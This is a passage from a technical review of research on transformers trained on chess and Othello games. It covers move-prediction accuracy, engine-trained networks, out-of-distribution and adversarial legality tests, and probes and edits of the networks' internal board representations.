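is positive. Here rₓ is an expert's expected reward on x, and g is the probability that the expert is the source when x comes up. In other words, experts have to supply more of the data where they are better. The specialists differ by 0.4 in accuracy and by 0.8 in their share of the games, so the product is 0.32. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a master finds the best move 90 per cent of the time, a beginner finds it 50 per cent of the time, and the master supplies 80 per cent of the games everywhere, the product is positive too, but the mixture reaches only 82 per cent.

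These experiments use invented facts in place of chess. Simulated experts, who each know only part of the truth, write sentences about fictional people and places, and a language model trains on those sentences. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1. Selection, in which experts wrote mostly about what they knew, worked even better. The model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the facts.

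Generalization was much harder. The model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both, and it succeeded in 34 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60 per cent, but Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selection. Chess middlegames resemble generalization in that the exact position is new, although handling a position similar to many recorded ones may be easier than combining two separate facts. The experiments show that all three routes are possible for a network trained by imitation, but not how much each contributes in chess.

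### Matching human moves

Some researchers want a model to play like people of a given strength, mistakes included. The best-known example is the Maia bots, which make many of the same mistakes as people, according to the project's website, Maia Chess. Researchers usually measure success by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. Tests generally leave out each side's first five moves, where memorised openings would raise the score. A perfect score is unattainable because even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

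In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced Allie, a model that reads a game as a list of moves, without the board position. It has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million Lichess games. Each move is one token, and both players' ratings come before the first move. Allie matched 55.7 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia networks when the one closest to the player's rating was used.

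Maia receives the position directly, while Allie has to reconstruct it from the moves, so Allie's lead suggests that having the history helps more than having to reconstruct the board hurts. In a cleaner comparison, the position-only version of the model in *Otter* (2026) matched 47.61 per cent of moves, and the full version, which also receives the earlier moves and the clock, matched 55.23 per cent. Maia-3, the network in *Chessformer*, receives both the board and the seven previous positions and holds the record at 57.1 per cent. A version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4 per cent, nearly the same as Allie, which has 70 times as many. The architectures differ in other ways too, but Allie probably uses part of its capacity to keep track of the pieces.

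A model can become much stronger while predicting human moves only slightly better. Four versions of Allie and the Maia bots played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. When Allie sampled its moves at temperature 1 and was given its opponent's rating as its own, it performed at about the right level against players rated 1100 (1134), but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Always playing the most probable move for a 2500-rated player raised its performance against the stronger group to 2260. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then added a search through possible continuations, guided by Allie's own predictions and longer where people would think longer. With search, Allie performed at 2528 against 2500-rated players, while the share of human moves it predicted correctly rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

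A gain of nearly 400 points in strength thus came with a gain of only 0.2 points in accuracy. A few moves decide most games, and they hardly affect accuracy averaged over all moves. A model can therefore be among the best available at predicting strong players' moves and still lose to those players regularly. Strong players calculate in the positions that matter most, and a single pass through Allie's network does not fully replace that calculation.

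### Learning from an engine's choices

The strongest chess networks that play without search do not imitate people. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games, discarded the human moves, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken 8,864 days to compute one after another. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimate from the position's FEN line and the move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots.

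Ruoss and colleagues also trained versions by what they call behavioural cloning, but the target was Stockfish's preferred move, and human players supplied only the positions. A high rating for such a network is evidence that a network can learn an engine's judgement, but not about what next-token training on human games produces.

Badanin's tests let us compare the two kinds of training on one scale. His own base network, CHSM8, learned from 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or more to predict each move from the moves before it. Each network in the table played about 1,000 games against Stockfish at its 2000 setting.

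| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Input | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model capped at 1500 | 51 million | human moves | moves as text | 1733 |
| CHSM8 | 210 million | human moves | moves | 1837 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | human moves | board positions | 2271 |
| Engine-trained, small | 9 million | Stockfish's estimates | board position | 2403 |
| Engine-trained, large | 270 million | Stockfish's estimates | board position | 2505 |

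The small engine-trained network has less than a twentieth of CHSM8's parameters but is rated 566 points higher. When Badanin continued CHSM8's training on games by players rated 2200 or more, its rating rose by only 53 points, from 1837 to 1890.

The labels do not explain the whole gap, however. The engine-trained networks also receive the board as input and run once for every legal move, not once per turn. Maia-3 learned from people and still rates 434 points above CHSM8, but it too receives the board as input, and Badanin set its rating input to 2800. *Chessformer* offers better evidence that the labels matter. It trained networks on games that engines had played against themselves and found that the type of network inside the engine made almost no difference to the result. It concluded that the strength of the teacher matters far more than the type of network the teacher uses.

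Engine labels do not guarantee strong play either. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of a FEN line and Stockfish's best move. The model reached a rating of 1788, but needed up to ten attempts per turn to produce a legal move. After training on half a billion tokens, 99 per cent of its moves were legal in test positions similar to the training data. For actual games with one attempt per turn, Zhang, Han and colleagues report only that more than 90 per cent of moves were legal.

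### What a rating can establish

A model that plays well for a whole game cannot be copying whole games. The 1000 model made about 38 moves per game on average, and after move 16 most middlegame positions are unique in its data. It therefore chose more than half of its moves in positions for which it probably had no record to copy, and it was playing an engine that was not among the players in the data. A model that only recited would have broken down once it ran out of recorded positions, as GPT-2 did after eight moves of the Najdorf.

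A rating is much weaker evidence of how the network chooses its moves. In Badanin's tests a chess library supplies the legal moves, so his ratings don't measure whether the network knows the rules. When he also hid illegal moves during training, the loss computed with those moves included rose from 3.3 to 6.4, because the network had never learned to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues' ratings are better evidence that a model knows the rules, since their models had to find legal moves themselves, though they had five attempts.

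A network's rating also depends on the opponent. Karvonen's network rates 36 points above CHSM8 when each plays Stockfish, but CHSM8 scored 75.1 per cent in 1,000 games between the two, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 190 points. A network may do well against one opponent because of that opponent's weaknesses.

Rare failures barely affect a rating. A model that fails completely in one position in a thousand would lose about 4 per cent of its 40-move games that way. This would lower an even score from 0.50 to 0.48 and the rating by about 14 points. The margin of error in Zhang and colleagues' calibration is at least three times as large.

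The games in these matches also stay fairly close to human ones, because they begin normally and both sides mostly play sensible moves. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie on real games, its most probable move was legal 100 per cent of the time, to the nearest tenth of a per cent. The figure was 99.9 per cent in games made of random legal moves and 96.6 per cent in random positions with the king in check.

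## Tests with unfamiliar positions and altered move histories

Researchers have looked for rare failures directly because these are hard to see in ratings. They must know what the training data contain to tell whether a position is unfamiliar, so the clearest tests use small networks trained from scratch on a known set of games.

These tests change either the position or the move history. In the first design, the model has to move on a kind of board that is missing from its training data, such as one with three white queens. In the second, the game reaches its board through unusual moves, or through the usual moves in a different order. The designs overlap for a model that reads only moves, because the only way to show it a strange board is to play the strange moves that lead there. A model that reads FEN can be given any board directly.

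### Ordinary boards, unusual requests

Toshniwal and colleagues ran an early test of this sort that kept the move histories from real games and changed only which piece the network was asked to move. They trained a network with the smallest GPT-2 design on 200,000 games in UCI notation, then gave it the first 51 to 100 half-moves of a game and the departure square of the next move. When that square held the piece the player really moved next, the network's most probable arrival square was legal 97.7 per cent of the time. When it held some other piece that could legally move, the figure fell to 91.9 per cent. With 15,000 training games, the two figures were 74.0 and 65.5 per cent, so more data improved both and narrowed the gap a little.

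Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a variant of the network on transcripts that occasionally included piece letters, which let them test whether it tracked where the pieces stood. Given a prefix of a game and the letter N, the network should output the square of a knight that can move. It gave a correct square 99.6 per cent of the time even for types of piece that did not move next in the actual game. When given the departure square of such a piece, however, the same network produced an illegal arrival square in 6.9 per cent of cases. It usually located the piece correctly but made more errors about where the piece could move, which also depends on blocking pieces and the safety of the king.

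### One board, two histories

The two versions of the 1979 game are an example of the same-position test, which checks whether a model gives the same output after two move orders that lead to the same position.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a measurement called sequence compression. They started from a weakness in the usual test, which counts legal moves. In one version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are seldom full. Differences between boards affect which moves are legal only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare long continuations as well as next moves.

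Suppose a smaller version of the game has two columns, A and B, with room for two discs each. The sequences AB and BA both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. If a model accepts the continuation AA after BA but not after AB, it makes a compression error.

Sequence distinction tests for the opposite mistake, treating different boards as the same. After AB there is one disc in each column, and after AA the first column is full. Two short continuations, A and BA, are legal only after AB, although the first move of BA is legal on both boards. For this pair of boards, recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after AB and rejects after AA, so a model that gets A right but accepts BA in both cases has a recall of one half. Precision is the share of the continuations that the model accepts only after AB that are in fact legal only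 after AB. The random program accepts every column on every board, so it passes the compression test perfectly, but its recall is zero.

Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. For two histories that lead to the same board, they sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether every move in them stays above the threshold after the other. A single miss gives the pair a compression score of zero. The score depends heavily on the length of the continuations. A network trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan scored 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next turn, and 50 per cent when they compared full continuations.

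"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies its measures to two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. It also tests the networks on games with detours, in which each move the network chooses has a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal move.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Fully legal games, no detours | Fully legal games, 10% detours |
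|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Without detours, the legality of their games would not distinguish these two networks. The synthetic-game network passes the same-position test almost perfectly, which is good evidence that next-token training can produce predictions that depend on the board position rather than on the moves that led to it.

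The zero for the championship network is harder to interpret. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, so ten moves into a game the 30 sampled continuations contain up to 1,500 further moves. If the network's probabilities after the two histories fell on opposite sides of the threshold for only one move in 500, a pair with 1,500 moves would still fail 95 per cent of the time. A network trained on real players' games can also reasonably give different probabilities after different histories, because the earlier moves are evidence of who is playing. A legal but weak move could easily have a probability of 1.2 per cent after one history and 0.8 per cent after the other, which the measure counts as a failure even though both probabilities are sensible.

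The detour test avoids this problem because it measures legality directly. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 45 per cent of 60-move games contain at least one. The championship network produced an illegal move in 34 per cent of its games, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to make it break a rule later. Its earlier perfect record depended on the games staying close to those it had learned from. Surface imitation would produce this result, but so would a network that tracks the board well in familiar games and badly in others.

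A later test applies the same-position idea to learning instead of play. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled histories, and collected its labels for other histories. They repeated this for 100 random labellings. They call this an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias is the way a learner tends to generalise from a small sample. Because the label depends only on the board, a network that generalises by board should give two histories of the same board the same label, and should often give different boards different labels.

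A transformer (the standard language-model design) already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on matching boards and 0.62 on different ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The earlier training gave no advantage by this measure, even though the trained transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

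The trained network confused different boards most often when they allowed the same moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for pairs with identical legal moves and about 0.63 for other pairs. Vafa and colleagues infer that it groups positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. That grouping would be enough to choose a legal next move, but two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later.

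One of the 2025 results points the other way. When the transformers had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, the one trained on Othello reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. The earlier training had evidently produced something useful for reasoning about boards, although a sample of 100 arbitrary labels did not reveal it. The probe measures how a network adapts to a new task, so it is only indirect evidence about how the network chooses moves.

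### Opponents that search for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity tested chess models against an opponent that tries to make them fail. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain purposeful games: 500,000 from a database of high-quality play, 8 million played by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million played by people on Lichess. The other three contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. Twelve networks were trained on next-token prediction, and the other twelve were trained to spread their probability equally over the legal moves. Half of each group also had to predict the board, which made almost no difference to the results.

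The network plays Black and always takes its most probable move. Each of 1,000 games begins with ten moves from a training game, after which White chooses legal moves in one of five ways. White succeeds if the network writes an illegal move or ends the game too early.

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on 8 million Stockfish games, 16 million Lichess games or 10 million random games made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 94.65 to 96.71 per cent for those trained on 500,000 games. But none of the 24 networks always played legally, and for most of them, at least one way of choosing White's moves led the network to make an illegal move in nearly every game.

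The network trained by next-token prediction on the Lichess games was among the most resistant. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because the games stayed close to human ones, so they repeated the test with openings made of random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which White succeeded against the network.

| How White chooses its move | Opening from training data | 20 random half-moves | 40 random half-moves | 60 random half-moves |
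|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as probable as possible | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Picks a random legal move | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Picks the move the network finds least probable | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Picks the legal move the network finds most probable | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Makes a board-state probe as wrong as possible | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |

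The strongest attack, in the first row, needs access to the network's probabilities. For every legal move, White finds the illegal reply to which the network gives the highest probability, then plays the move for which that probability is greatest. The attack in the third row is the worst-case form of the detours that Vafa and colleagues used in Othello. It was no more effective than random play, probably because most moves to which a network gives low probability are just random moves to it. The weakness of the last attack is relevant to whether the network uses its internal board, a question that belongs with the other evidence from inside the network.

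These success rates are compatible with the high legality figures. On test games, 99.85 per cent of this network's moves were legal, so a network making 35 moves per game would complete about 95 per cent of games without an illegal move. Soundness, however, requires that the network never make an illegal move, and White's search finds positions where it does, which ordinary games rarely reach. For a usable policy, average performance over the positions its own play leads to matters more than the worst case, unless it faces an opponent that can search for its errors.

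The random openings are a more serious problem for the view that the network has learned the rules in general. The tests in the second row involve no search for errors, yet the failure rate still rises from 11 to 50 per cent as the boards become less like those in human games. But in half of the games that began with 60 random half-moves, the network played a random opponent without breaking a rule. Memorised openings cannot explain that result, and it is hard to see how simple local patterns could be enough.

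The success rates also overstate how poorly the network knows the rules, because they count false endings. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, mostly because somebody resigned, agreed to a draw or ran out of time. The network learned to stop early too, which isn't evidence that it failed to learn the rules. When White played the moves the network ranked highest, the attack succeeded in 28.7 per cent of games, but only 3 points of that came from illegal moves and 21 from false endings. Imitating resignations can't explain all the false endings, though. The random games contain no resignations, yet false endings still accounted for about half of the strongest attack's successes against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games.

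Against opponents that move at random, the networks trained on random games did much worse than the one trained on Lichess games. Among those trained by next-token prediction, the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 67 per cent of games and the Lichess network in 11 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that a network that has learned good moves chooses from a narrower range of moves, which keeps the game in familiar lines of play. The Lichess network's games were also shorter, which may account for part of the difference. They lasted about 50 half-moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on random games, so the Lichess network had about half as many chances to fail.

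The sampling procedure also affects how often attacks succeed. In games with familiar openings, the strongest attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time when the Lichess network always chose its most probable token, and 65 per cent when it sampled from the four most probable.

Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the errors by type. Moves from an empty square or with an opponent's piece clearly show that the network has lost track of the board. But two other types were among the most common for every network. In one, the network picks a piece that cannot move at all, for instance because it is blocked or the king is in check. The other is a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Networks trained by next-token prediction on the large sets of purposeful games had most trouble with pawns, while those trained on random games had most trouble with the king. Some of these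 errors could still come from tracking the board incorrectly, but they fit the theoretical expectation that training with this loss does little to teach a rule that rarely matters.

Many networks also became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 half-moves, the maximum length of the training games. The problem was worst in networks that had learned from large datasets to give every legal move equal probability. One of them made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on Lichess test games but failed in 91 per cent of games against a random opponent. Those games lasted about 130 half-moves after the opening on average.

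Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden break as a sign that the networks have no representation of the board independent of the game's length. A simpler possible explanation is that the networks tracked the board correctly up to half-move 150 and then failed because part of them was untrained. Networks of the GPT-2 design learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and no training game went past that half-move. The failure makes the networks useless for very long games, but it is weak evidence about what happens in shorter ones.

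### Strange boards given directly

When a transcript model makes an illegal move in an unfamiliar position, it may have lost track of the pieces, or it may have tracked them correctly and misapplied the rules. A network that reads FEN can't lose track of the pieces, because the input states where they are. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network of this kind to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. Their results are therefore evidence about what a transformer can learn from board positions and an engine's moves, and only indirect evidence about training on transcripts.

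The researchers first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn promotes. They did not restrict the network's output to legal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
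| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The boards in the last row are artificial, with 3 to 15 white knights, 2 to 4 white rooks and the two kings. Nothing in the training data resembles them, yet nine moves in ten were legal. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, one that blocks an attack on its own king. A piece was pinned in 342 of these puzzles. As with Balogh and Jelasity's networks, the hard cases are those in which legality depends on a distant part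 of the board.

Agreement with Stockfish is harder to compare between rows. A puzzle usually has one good move, but a starting position has many, so a player can choose a good one that Stockfish doesn't rank first. With a dozen extra knights against a lone king, many moves probably win, so a score of 2 per cent need not mean that the network plays badly there. The two rows of puzzles give the fairest comparison, and agreement drops only slightly between them, from 70.5 to 67.7 per cent.

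The loss of strength is clearer in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4. In standard chess it finished third of the six players, between levels 3 and 2. In Chess960, which changes the starting position, it finished fifth, between levels 1 and 0, a drop of about two levels. Its share of legal moves fell only from 99.92 to 99.36 per cent.

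On Lichess, where the network played both people and bots, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550), with margins of about 50 points each. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish calculates in the same way whatever the starting position, whereas people also can't use their memorised openings in Chess960. If so, the network's Lichess rating stayed stable because its opponents got worse too.

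A more drastic variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them instead of by checkmate. The network still made legal moves 96 per cent of the time but finished last in its tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so the network could have won its games as Black without working out the new goal.

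Rules seem to transfer better than strategy because a knight moves the same way on every board, whereas the value of a move depends on plans, typical piece placements and what counts as winning. Testing only whether moves are legal will therefore make a policy look more general than it is.

### Tracking strange boards from moves alone

The other half of the problem is working out the board from the moves, which a network can do without choosing any. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every half-move: the piece on each of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, any en passant square and the two move counters. An output counts as correct only if all of these are right. Unlike a next-token model, these networks received the true position as a target at every step of training.

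Walker and Lyons tested them on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Random games average about 328 half-moves, compared with 69 for human games, so they also tested on random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct positions for transformers of four sizes.

| Parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
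|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 26.69 | 12.38 | 2.63 |
| 8 million | 74.44 | 39.10 | 8.58 |
| 18 million | 99.86 | 92.51 | 59.45 |
| 37 million | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |

The two larger transformers perform almost identically on human games. On random games shortened to the same length, the 18-million-parameter network makes about three times as many errors as the largest one. The largest network gets about one position in 38 wrong in these random games, compared with one in 2,500 in human games. It tracks 99.6 per cent of human games without an error, but only 76.6 per cent of the random games.

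Recall of training positions does not explain the success on human games. If the counters are ignored, 22.5 per cent of the human test positions had also occurred in training, but the largest transformer was still 99.95 per cent accurate on the rest. Random games were an unfamiliar kind of game, but unknown moves do not explain the failures on them, since every move in them also appears somewhere in the training data.

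Accuracy also falls as games get longer. In full random games, the largest transformer got almost every position entirely right during the first 20 half-moves, 73 per cent around half-move 250, and almost none after half-move 400. Even then, 96 per cent of the separate parts of each predicted position were correct. Some errors were only in the two move counters, which have little to do with play. Ignoring these counters raises the overall accuracy for full-length random games from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent.

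The architecture makes some difference. Walker and Lyons also tested three recurrent designs, which update a running summary of the game with each move, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves. At 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks got 96.6 to 99.1 per cent of positions right in human games, compared with 74.4 per cent for the transformer. At the largest size, the best of them, Mamba-3, reached 99.0 per cent on the shortened random games and 81.1 per cent on the full ones. Another, Gated DeltaNet, did better than the transformer on the shortened games but worse on the full ones.

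These networks lose track in random games even though they were taught about the board far more directly than next-token training allows. This suggests that some of the weakness Balogh and Jelasity found after random openings comes from learning on human games, whatever the training objective. But a lack of strange positions in the data can't be the whole explanation. Balogh and Jelasity also trained four networks on 10 million random games, which consist mostly of such positions, and the strongest attack still succeeded against each network in at least 97 per cent of games.

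## What the network represents inside

Researchers often can't tell from an illegal move whether the network lost track of the pieces or misapplied a rule, so they also study the numbers it computes between reading the game and writing the next move.

### How a probe reads the board

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to a vector of numbers, the activations, and the network computes its prediction from the vector that leaves the last layer. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained chess networks whose vectors contain 512 numbers, then trained linear probes to read the board from them. For one square and one layer, the probe computes

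P = softmax(A · W),

where A is the activation vector, W is a table of 512 × 13 weights, and softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. The 13 classes are an empty square and the six kinds of piece for each side.

To train the probes, Karvonen ran 10,000 new games through the finished network, compared the probes' outputs with the true boards, and adjusted the probes' weights, W. The network's own weights stayed fixed. Karvonen then tested the probes on another 10,000 games.

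The probe is deliberately weak. It can only take weighted sums of the 512 numbers, so it cannot replay the game. Its raw accuracy is still a poor measure of what the network has learned. A chessboard always has at least 32 empty squares, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right about at least half the board. A network with random weights also preserves some information about the moves, because its layers mix the input without destroying it. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. In Karvonen's tests those probes got about 75 per cent of squares right, and only accuracy above that level is evidence of learning.

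A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, without changing the transcript. If the predicted moves then fit the altered board, the text can't explain the change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the network uses its representation as a stand-in for the board.

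### The Othello experiments

Li and colleagues introduced this approach with their Othello network. In Othello, a new disc flips every line of enemy discs that it encloses, so one square can change colour many times. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had an error rate of 20.4 per cent at best, not far below the 26.7 per cent for a random network. A probe with an extra layer reduced the error rate to 1.7 per cent. On a random network, the same probe had an error rate of about 25 per cent, so it was not computing the board by itself.

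Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

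To change one disc on the internal board, Li and colleagues edited several layers in a row, because later layers would otherwise pick up unedited information about the old board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised sequences cannot account for that result, because no training transcript leads to such a board.

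Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. When they erased a disc this way, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

However, the network does not always work out the full board before it finds the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the complete set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares become legal as an Othello board fills up, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the network computes legal moves in more than one way at once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a network with a single layer and a single attention head, the component that moves information between tokens,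 plays legal Othello moves about 95 per cent of the time.

The network has only eight layers, so it can't work out the board by replaying 60 moves one after another. Researchers who analyzed it in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large number of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a disc has just landed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is.

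This helps to reconcile the probes with the failures in the previous section. Thousands of local rules can produce an almost perfect board in ordinary games and still go wrong when an unusual game combines them in a new way. The dispute is also partly about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a growing agreement to use the term for any internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. By this definition, the Othello network has a world model even if it computes the board with many local rules rather than a general procedure for working out what each move does.

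### Karvonen's chess networks

The Othello edits worked on a network trained on random games but worked poorly on one trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset, with 132,921 games, was too small. He turned to chess and downloaded 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many.

Karvonen trained two networks to predict PGN, without headers, one character at a time. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time, and the larger one 99.8 per cent. Against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, which he puts at about 1300 Elo, the smaller network scored 46 per cent and the larger 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. In a random sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth move of each side, so the networks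 were not reproducing memorised games.

The best probes read 99.1 per cent of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, where they get about one square wrong in every four boards. They are accurate on occupied squares as well as empty ones. Karvonen also computed an F1 score for each kind of piece, which is high only if the probe finds most of those pieces and rarely reports one that isn't there. For the knights of the player to move, the score was 0.997 in the larger network and 0.499 in its random copy.

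Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal board. He let the network choose a move, such as pawn c2 to c3, then subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the PGN text unchanged and sampled five new moves at temperature 1. He did this for 5,000 positions and checked the moves against both the real board and the board without the piece.

| Network | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal on the altered board (%) |
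|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 50 million parameters, piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 25 million parameters, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 25 million parameters, piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited networks score only about 41 per cent on the altered board because Karvonen always deleted a piece that the network was about to move. An edit that merely made moves from c2 less likely would therefore achieve much of the rise to 92 per cent. The column for the real board provides better evidence. After the edit, 14.6 per cent of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0 per cent were illegal on the altered one. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen move to the deleted pawn's square. The edit changed which moves the network made with other pieces, as expected if the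 network uses its internal board to choose moves.

The edits were imprecise, which may explain why the share of legal moves did not return to 99.9 per cent. Deleting the c2 pawn also blurred the network's representation of the other pawns. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move, about 98 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board. That figure is an upper bound, because he was searching for strengths that produced legal moves.

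### Can the network play better than it does?

Estimating the players' strength should help a network predict human moves, and Karvonen also looked for such an estimate. He trained probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using moves 25 to 35 of each game. The probes were right 90.5 per cent of the time in the larger network and 69.3 per cent in a copy with random weights. The training text contained no ratings, so the network must have inferred skill from the moves.

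To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He then added the difference between the two averages, a "skill vector", to the activations or subtracted it from them while the network played Stockfish. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the networks' percentage scores over 5,000 games.

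| Network and start | Unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

(The 69.6 per cent differs from the 64 per cent above because Karvonen limited Stockfish by the number of positions it searched in these games, not by time.)

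The random openings cut the larger network's score to 17 per cent. Openings that happened to favour one side cannot explain the fall, because they would pull the score towards 50 per cent. Under the Elo formula, the fall equals about 420 rating points. The skill vector restored about 230 of them, but added only 23 points in games from the normal start.

Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. His skill probe supports this explanation, classifying 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The theory of mixed players also predicts this behaviour. If he is right, the network can play considerably better in strange positions than it does by default, and it does poorly there partly because it accurately imitates poor players.

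The vector may instead contain a general signal for "orderly position". Games between strong players differ from games between weak ones in more than skill. By move 25, for instance, they probably have more balanced material and safer kings. Adding the vector to the activations during a chaotic game may bring them closer to those the later layers were trained on. If so, the network would still have unused ability, but not because it had inferred a weak player.

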